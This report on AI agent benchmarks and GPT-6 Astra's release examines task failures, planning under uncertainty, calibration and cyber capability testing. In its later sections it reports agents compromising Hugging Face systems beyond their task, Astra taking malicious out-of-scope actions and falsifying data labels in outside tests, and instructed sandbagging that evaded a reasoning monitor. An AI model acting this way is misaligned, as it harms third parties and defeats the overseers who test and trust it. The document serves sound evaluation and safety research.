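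Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to missing professional knowledge. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of using the software a specialist would use. In one X-ray task, an agent had to decide which of two readers had marked each of nine images better. It studied only a few images closely and judged the rest from the coordinates of the marks. All of the required files were there, but the agent scored 33%.

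A low pass rate can also come from a strict rule for passing. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, October 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks that would each take a professional about two working days. Professionals wrote around 50 yes-or-no criteria for a typical task, and an AI judge passes an attempt only if it meets all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 24% of attempts. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria would pass only 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). Much of the failed work may therefore have been nearly right, but some of the errors were serious, such as carrying a wrong figure through an otherwise consistent analysis.

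### Why experts reject work that looks finished

One possible reason is that the agents don't know the reviewers' standards. Reviewers may have firm views on how to name a function without having written them down. This could explain many of the rejections for code quality, although an agent can often learn a project's conventions by reading the existing code. It is a poor explanation for the research failures, because the agents had the NeurIPS review form and still broke explicit rules, such as the page limit, which both papers exceeded.

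The lack of human feedback could also matter. Few people get a substantial piece of work accepted without revising it, and METR's agents had no chance to revise theirs. The research agents revised their work repeatedly, but only in response to AI reviewers. Comments from a human expert halfway through might have helped more.

Of the three explanations, weak judgement about what matters best fits the research projects. The agents received the decisive objections and had time and money left to act on them, but they dealt with minor complaints and kept the flawed design. If this is the main problem, it is the most worrying of the three for generalisation, because a company can write down its standards or review a draft, but it can't anticipate every decision an agent will face in a new kind of work.

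An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same tasks under four conditions, with reviewers who don't know which condition produced the work. If only one explanation were true, the acceptance rates should look roughly like this:

| What the agent receives | Unstated standards | No feedback | Weak judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | Low | Low | Low |
| The task and the reviewers' written standards | High | Low | Low |
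| The same, plus a human review listing every fault in random order, and time to revise | High | High | Low |
| The same, with the most serious faults marked | High | High | Higher |

The last two conditions matter most. They contain the same criticisms, so a large difference in acceptance between them would show that the agent could fix the faults but not tell which were serious. If acceptance stayed low even with the serious faults marked, the agent would probably lack the knowledge or creativity to fix them.

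METR's agents were in the first condition. The research agents were close to the third, but their reviews came from AI, so their failure is only suggestive. Competent people who are new to the project should do the same tasks under the same conditions, since reviewers might reject most of their first attempts too. The reviewers would also need to write down their standards before seeing any of the agents' work. Otherwise they could easily turn the standards into instructions for fixing the agents' particular mistakes, which would give the agents the judgement that the experiment is meant to measure.

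## Everyday requests with missing or conflicting information

Everyday requests, such as arranging a dinner, take far less expertise than writing a research paper, but people often leave out information the agent needs, and the files it can search may be out of date. In tests from 2026, the best agents completed most such requests, but they tended to fail on the same ones every time. Agents also often carried on when a necessary fact was missing.

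### What uncertainty adds to planning

In a PDDL puzzle, the solver knows every relevant fact. Under partial observability, the agent can't see everything that matters to its choice, so it has to hold beliefs, which are probabilities for the different ways the world might be. It also has more options. It can look for more information, ask someone, act on what it already has, or stop.

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent starts with a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state s of the world. When it makes an observation o, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

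b′(s) = P(o | s) · b(s) / Σ P(o | s′) · b(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, and that calculation includes the value of anything the action would reveal.

Suppose an agent has to pick a restaurant for four friends. They would prefer a bistro, which is worth 10 points if it's open and 0 if it's closed. A pizzeria is certainly open and worth 7. The only evidence about the bistro is an old web page, so the agent estimates a 60% chance that it's open. On average the bistro is worth 6 points, so the pizzeria is the better choice.

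Now suppose the agent can call the bistro first but loses half a point for doing so. It would send the friends to the bistro if it's open and to the pizzeria if not, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 − 0.5 = 8.3 points. The agent should therefore call first and, if the bistro is open, choose it, even though it would have rejected the bistro without calling.

A less reliable check can still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent can only search the user's inbox, where it has an 80% chance of finding a closure notice if the bistro is closed, and no chance if it's open. If it finds nothing, the probability that the bistro is open rises from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. After deducting the same half point for checking, searching first is worth 7.7 points, still better than going straight to the pizzeria. But if the agent had been 95% sure from the start that the bistro was open,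 even the phone call wouldn't be worthwhile, because going straight there would be worth 9.5 points and ringing first only 9.35.

### How ShellBench works

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 24 November 2026) reports how 12 models handled 100 everyday tasks. The researchers grouped similar requests from a set of more than 10 million that people had made to personal AI assistants, all anonymised, and had developers build tasks around the common kinds. A typical task has a request of about 40 words and a simulated workspace of nearly 200 files, such as emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs. Some workspaces also contain outdated records and phishing emails.

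Each model ran in five harnesses, except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ran in four. Each of the 59 pairings of model and harness ran at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each level, for a total of 53,100 runs.

GPT-6.1 Sol grades attempts at 90 of the tasks against a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually seven or eight. Some criteria concern correctness, and others concern safety, such as keeping a private note out of a reply. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The other ten tasks are graded by ordinary code tests.

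The table gives each model's results as percentages, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. The last column leaves out two kinds of criteria, and the dinner task below shows why.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed three times out of three | Single attempts, without source and outdated-information criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 72.8 |
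| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 67.2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 26.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 64.1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7 | 19.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9 | 18.5 | 56.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 19.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 7.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 38.4 |

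The top three are too close to rank with confidence, particularly since one of them was also the judge. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions on single criteria agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails, so some of the failed attempts were probably fine. In another check, the judge marked 40 pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

The choice of harness made little difference on average, with means between 42.9% and 45.2%, but it mattered a lot for some models. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where almost a fifth of its runs left no files. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that the study did not cover the companies' own consumer products, such as Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet. Those products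 may give different results.

### The dinner task

In one task, the user wants a single dinner recommendation for four people that evening. The agent must also rule out the options that nearly fit and cite the exact files behind its decision on budget and timing. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but according to an email from the same day, it has closed for a private hire. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at the farther of its two branches. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The right answer is Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a booking and noted both allergies.

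The agents resolved these conflicts almost every time, choosing the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. Yet only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name all the files that the criteria required. The user did ask for the files, so leaving any out is a real mistake, but it's much less serious than sending four people to a closed restaurant, which would also be marked as a fail.

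Koc and colleagues therefore rescored the attempts without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and removing either set of criteria alone raised it by about eight points. The weaker models gained more, so these two requirements account for part of the gap between them and Astra.

Forgetting to list a file is weak evidence about planning, but relying on an outdated record is the kind of error a test of conflicting information should catch. However, an answer can also fail some of the criteria on outdated information just because it doesn't mention that a record is old. Astra probably gets the substance of these tasks right 70% to 75% of the time.

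Other failures were more worrying. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In one about a clinic appointment, 16% offered a time that clashed with the user's work or family commitments, and 11% failed to ask the clinic to confirm the new time and keep the old appointment in the meantime. The most common safety failure, in 79.5% of attempts, was not arranging cover for a child's school pickup, but that figure includes answers that never mentioned the pickup.

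### Three attempts at the same task

If Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every attempt, whatever the task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 1 − 0.375³ = 95% of tasks and all three times on 0.625³ = 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%. Together with the single-attempt rate, they fix the rest of the distribution:

| Successes in three attempts | Expected with the same chance on every task | Astra |
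|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

The failures cluster in particular tasks. Astra succeeded on the third attempt in about 91% of cases where it had succeeded twice before, but in only about 13% of cases where it had failed twice. Retrying therefore helps much less than the average success rate would imply, and the user still has to recognise which attempt was right.

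As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the failures seem to depend more on the particular task than on random slips. The cause could be a missing skill or a consistent habit, since either would produce the same numbers. In the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it didn't name its sources in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw. The model was clearly able to name its sources, and the harness affected whether it did.

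A person with a recurring request can learn a lot by trying it a few times, since the agent will probably keep doing what it did before. For a new kind of request, they know little beyond Astra's average performance, and they can't tell in advance whether the task is among the half that Astra reliably completes or the quarter that it reliably fails.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026) shows the same clustering. It tested 24 models, including GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 750 tasks using real online tools. The best model succeeded on all three attempts at 51% of tasks. For the strongest models, the single-attempt success rate was only seven or eight percentage points higher. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 58% of the time would complete all three on 20% of tasks.

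On 31% of those tasks, no model succeeded reliably, partly because some of the tasks were flawed, as with SWE-bench. For 104 of the 750 tasks, even the benchmark's reference solution did not consistently produce the required results, and these tasks were about four times as likely as the others to be among that 31%.

### OpenAI's everyday benchmark

OpenAI announced LifeVal, its own test of everyday tasks, on 2 November 2026, according to Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted an assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks, the personal details they would share with the model, and criteria for judging the result. The tasks include finding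 a kindergarten after a move and planning meals for a parent just diagnosed with diabetes.

Astra's scores of 80% on LifeVal and 62.5% on ShellBench are compatible because the benchmarks use different tasks and marking. LifeVal's users described jobs they would like to hand over, while ShellBench's developers started from real requests and placed the relevant facts among many other files, some of them wrong. LifeVal also reports results such as 93.1% on a single task, which suggests that it gives partial credit. ShellBench, like DAYJOB, gives no credit for work that is nearly right.

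The choice between these two kinds of marking can change a score greatly. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects with thousands of source files, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of individual criteria than any other model but met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models on this test usually met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

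LifeVal is more useful for comparing the two OpenAI models. A rise of 31 points on the same tasks in about nine months is substantial. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own models, and may have trained Astra on similar errands, so the rise doesn't show how much better Astra is at unfamiliar kinds of errands.

### A grid game with hidden and changing conditions

In ShellBench, the conflicting records do not change while the agent reads them. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) introduces a harder setting, a grid game whose conditions change during play. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the player knows the goal from the start, which is to collect three keys and leave through a door.

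The player sees only the 25 cells around it, and each may be shown incorrectly up to 20% of the time. Moves sometimes fail. Some tiles follow an undisclosed rule. Using one yields a key half the time if the player has plenty of energy, but can create a hazard if energy is low. Hazards spread, the "weather" can change how reliable moves are, and every 50 steps the player jumps to another part of the map. After 100 steps, the player's moves become less reliable and looking around uses more resources.

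The player can pay energy to widen its view for one turn or to reveal hidden cells, so it faces the restaurant problem again and again. These are the percentages of games won, out of 50 for each grid size:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (without thinking) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

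With 50 games, each of the larger percentages has a margin of error of about 11 to 14 points, so the changes in ranking between grid sizes may be chance. The overall decline is less likely to be chance, since the four stronger models together won 45% of games on the smallest grid and 31.5% on the largest, where much more of the map is out of sight.

The models differed widely in how much information they sought. At the start, GPT-5 mini spent energy on looking around more often than the other strong models did, while Qwen3 spent its early energy on using tiles without first checking its surroundings. GPT-5 mini took the fewest steps in the games it won. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take this as a sign of a more efficient strategy, but GPT-5 mini won fewer of the 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 games than the other strong models, and its wins may have been on the easier maps.

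Poor handling of uncertainty doesn't account for every loss. By default the map contains only two of the three keys, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell, and even a sensible player can fail to get it. The harness also made it hard to maintain beliefs, because it required the model to reply with a single action and no explanation, and showed it only a short history of recent actions and events. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly once its harness preserved its reasoning, and these models might have done better with somewhere to keep a map.

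Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time, with surprising results. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another part of the map every ten steps. They suggest that such disruption can help a player explore. However, each result comes from only five games, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

### Contradictions and missing facts

Sometimes no amount of looking will help, and the agent should stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested this in June on 12 models from 2024 and 2025. They took 100 tasks that a model could solve and made each one impossible in four ways. They added a contradiction, removed necessary information, removed a necessary tool, or made a necessary image unavailable. The table shows how often each model correctly refused, in per cent:

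| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 | 56 | 72 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
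| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 | 35 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72 | 11 | 7 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76 | 31 | 29 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61 | 10 | 2 | 44 |

Every model was better at noticing contradictions than missing information, with averages of 72% and 33%. This is probably because a contradiction is visible in the request itself, as when a user wants a hotel that costs both under £50 and over £100 a night. When a user asks for a train ticket but gives no date, the model has to work out what a booking requires before it can notice that the date is missing. Models often filled such gaps with an assumption or an invented fact.

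A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, but none of the models did so. In 300 other cases, a tool had broken but a substitute was available, and no model refused more than 2% of the time.

Recognising impossible tasks may not be a single ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 12 models at noticing missing information but the worst at noticing a missing image. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was worse at noticing missing information, so newer models aren't always better at this.

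Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover the whole problem of planning under uncertainty. It doesn't test whether a model updates its beliefs as evidence comes in. In everyday use, the best response to a missing date is usually to ask for it, and a model that rarely refuses might still be good at asking.

### Can an agent tell when it is out of its depth?

An agent that fails on a quarter of tasks would be much safer if it could tell early that it was failing. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents can do this on research questions that require many web searches or expert knowledge. They used five open models: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. At every step, the agent had to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated how uncertain the model was about each word it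 produced.

At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is no better than guessing). No measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through, or reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Combining several measures didn't help.

The likely reason is that agents change direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then jumped to 85% when it found the right man. The earlier figures were for approaches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change. Confidence became much more informative after the last change of direction.

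The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through a run, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. A harness that stopped every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but mostly because it would have stopped nearly every run. About 64% of the runs it stopped would have failed, barely above the overall failure rate of 62%. At the end of a run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

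Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and, if its final confidence is low, restarting it with a hint that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider. The hint may be important, since retrying without one rarely solved the ShellBench tasks that Astra had already failed twice.

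Restarting works for research because searching the web changes nothing. An agent that has already cancelled the old clinic appointment can't undo that by starting again. In programming tasks, where actions do have lasting effects, early confidence was a somewhat better guide, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point across three models. Li and colleagues think this is because agents have less freedom to change direction in these tasks. They did not test errands such as shopping, so it's unclear how much warning early confidence would give in everyday tasks. For now, it's safer for the harness to keep emails, bookings and payments as drafts until the agent finishes and states its final confidence.

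## The release of GPT-6 Astra and other deployment decisions

People who decide whether to use or release an agent rarely have test results for every job it will do. They can trust it with work that its skills don't carry over to, which is the main danger for a company handing its paperwork to an agent. They can instead assume that it can't do something because nobody has tested it, a mistake that matters most when the untested ability could do serious harm. OpenAI had to guard against both mistakes in August and September 2026, when it decided how to release GPT-6 Astra.

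### The cost of trusting an agent too far

Suppose a correct result is worth 10 points to a company, an error that nobody catches costs 100, and an error that someone catches costs nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the staff catch a share c of its errors, the expected value of handing over one task is

V = 10p − 100(1 − p)(1 − c).

On familiar work, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the staff catch 80% of its errors, so each task is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points. On a new kind of work, the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the staff catch only half of its errors, so each task is worth 6 − 20 = −14 points. Here are all four combinations:

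| | Staff catch 80% of errors | Staff catch 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 7 | 4 |
| Agent succeeds 60% of the time | −2 | −14 |

The company would lose 9 points from the lower success rate alone and 3 from the weaker checking alone. It would lose 21 from both together, because the staff would miss a larger share of a larger number of errors. Success rates and checking are likely to get worse together, since work that is new to the agent is often new to the people checking it. A bookkeeper who has seen thousands of expense claims will quickly spot a wrong one, but may not notice a missing clause in the company's first software licence.

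Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at ShellBench's everyday tasks, so a success rate of 60% is not especially pessimistic. At 60%, the staff would have to catch 85% of the errors for the company to break even, compared with only 10% at a success rate of 90%.

The company could still benefit from delegating the new work. If a specialist could catch every error for 3 points per task, each task would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 points. After a few dozen checked tasks, the company would have its own estimate of the agent's success rate and could decide whether to check less.

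The harm an error does matters as much as the agent's skill. If an uncaught error took away 1,000 points instead of 100, even the familiar work would be worth −11 points per task with the same agent and staff.

### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had placed its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity. The next level is Critical, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

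- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level. OpenAI had not finished testing, but it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This was a sensible way to avoid the second mistake, because a false alarm would cause OpenAI some delay, while wrongly assuming that Astra lacked the ability could have led to serious attacks.

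OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. The first is that Astra may be at the Critical level. The second is that in July, OpenAI agents acted outside their assigned task and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Part of the evidence came from benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%.

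Contamination may have inflated this score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol scored 5.5%.

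Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published, so its sevenfold lead over Sol on the new set is good evidence that its skill carries over to new flaws of the same kind. The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much contamination mattered, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The scoring may also differ, since ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds.

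The rest of the evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack on it. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

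The first condition in the framework refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes only these two successes in detail. The Critical label is therefore partly a generalisation from a few targets to many. This generalisation seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are very different and both are among the best-protected software in common use. However, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and TNW (2026) pointed out the day after the launch that nobody had independently reproduced the figures in the announcement.

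### When a failed test shows little

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools or training. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out.

Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra before its release. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. But none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra did break into well-protected systems in OpenAI's own tests, which ran for up to 29 hours at a time with web access and as many as 64 helper agents. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded that it couldn't. The targets differed too, so the comparison doesn't show whether Astra succeeded in OpenAI's tests because of the running time, the web access,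 the helper agents or the targets.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If a capable model would pass their test 70% of the time and an incapable one never would, a failure lowers the probability to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 23%.

If better elicitation meant that a capable model would pass the test 95% of the time, a model that failed would have only about a 5% chance of being capable. This pass rate is hard to estimate for a new model because the testers have no copy that they know is capable to try the test on.

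Refusals can also hide an ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra got 38 right, or 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it refused or only partly answered another 16, and if it could have answered ten of those correctly, it would have reached 80%. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counts all 16 as correct, which gives 90%. Partly for this reason, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

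OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses, for its most dangerous biology tests. This version doesn't always score higher than the ordinary one. In predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI reports whichever score is higher.

OpenAI describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and its release of GPT-6 Cyber in November supported this for cybersecurity. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised research on security flaws. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says it does better than Astra at most cyber tasks, even those Astra doesn't refuse. The extra training may have taught the model new skills instead of bringing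 out ones it already had. Either way, September's tests did not show the limit of what someone could get from Astra with further training.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning noticed fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught Sol's nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra tried it.

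Testers can still make a fairly convincing case that a model lacks an ability if they have tried several methods, given the model plenty of time and found that further effort no longer helps. OpenAI judged Astra to be below the High level for AI self-improvement based partly on its performance on realistic work. Astra fixed about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. This was better than Sol but below the level OpenAI had set.

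Such a conclusion may not stay useful for long. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for self-improvement. OpenAI may still have been right about the September model, but anyone who had planned on "Astra" being below High would have had to reconsider within eleven weeks.

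### What OpenAI restricted and for whom

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Everyone could use it for ordinary work, including reviewing code for security problems and fixing them. The public version refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a sample attack to prove a flaw is real.

A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to offer some of these functions more widely through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. The public version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for sample attacks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of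 which fall outside the programme's purpose.

OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, which lose access to most work that could serve either attack or defence. In biology, a separate programme gives vetted research organisations sensitive help that other users can't get.

OpenAI warned that these protections might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks.

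### What a test without failures shows

OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra would stay within its assigned task in untested situations. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible security problems and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. (Other OpenAI documents give 48% and 56% for Sol.) OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, so the result is some evidence of how it behaves in new situations.

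To see how much a perfect record can show, suppose an agent processes 300 invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials n, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a failure.

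This limit applies only to invoices drawn from the same distribution as the 300. If a tenth of the agent's work later consists of supplier disputes, and the agent fails on 12% of those, its overall failure rate could be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%. More than half of the failures would then come from work that the test didn't include.

The trials also have to be independent. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less evidence than single attempts at 300 tasks, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In the worst case, where all three attempts at a task always have the same outcome, the limit is about 3% instead of 1%.

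In outside tests, a small change in instructions affected how often Astra falsified data. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked Astra to label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on its falsification rate at about 0.015%. When Astra did the same task without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is still rare but about eleven times that limit.

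The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard security problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including attacks on simulated open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra had never attacked OpenAI's planted target, and someone who knew only that result could easily have expected no malicious actions in AISI's runs.

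Testing can also change how a model behaves. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The AISI couldn't tell how far Astra's suspicion that its surroundings were simulated had affected its actions. If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, a perfect record is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks only targets it believes are fake.

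To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI acknowledges that these results are more representative of its employees' use than of its customers', because the two groups use the model differently.

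OpenAI's documents draw different conclusions from this evidence. The launch announcement says that customers can delegate with "greater confidence" in Astra's judgement. The system card describes the tests as some evidence of generalisation, and six days after the release OpenAI expanded it to stress that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less than Sol in many kinds of work, but it is not enough to estimate how often Astra will overstep in untested kinds of work.

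### Rules for models and rules for uses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has some rules that apply to a model because of what it can do and others that apply to particular uses of it. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer brings it to market. Developers of such models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

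This definition requires breadth but not transfer, so it would also cover a model whose developer had trained it separately for each kind of work, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. This probably doesn't matter much for the law, since nobody could foresee all the uses of such a model either.

Company thresholds such as OpenAI's are narrower. They depend on a specific dangerous ability, whether or not the model is capable in other fields.

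The case for rules of either sort is that harm can come from uses that nobody declared. Attackers lie about their purpose, and as OpenAI points out, they can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. An agent can also go beyond the use it was given, as Astra did in the AISI's simulation. And a model can do damage during training, before it has any customers, which is why OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use.

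Capability is hard to measure, and setting thresholds for it takes considerable judgement. OpenAI set the warning levels for its newest biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Training compute is easier to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do. A rule based on capability can also burden harmless work, because it applies to a powerful model whether the customer is writing a poem or testing a power station's defences.

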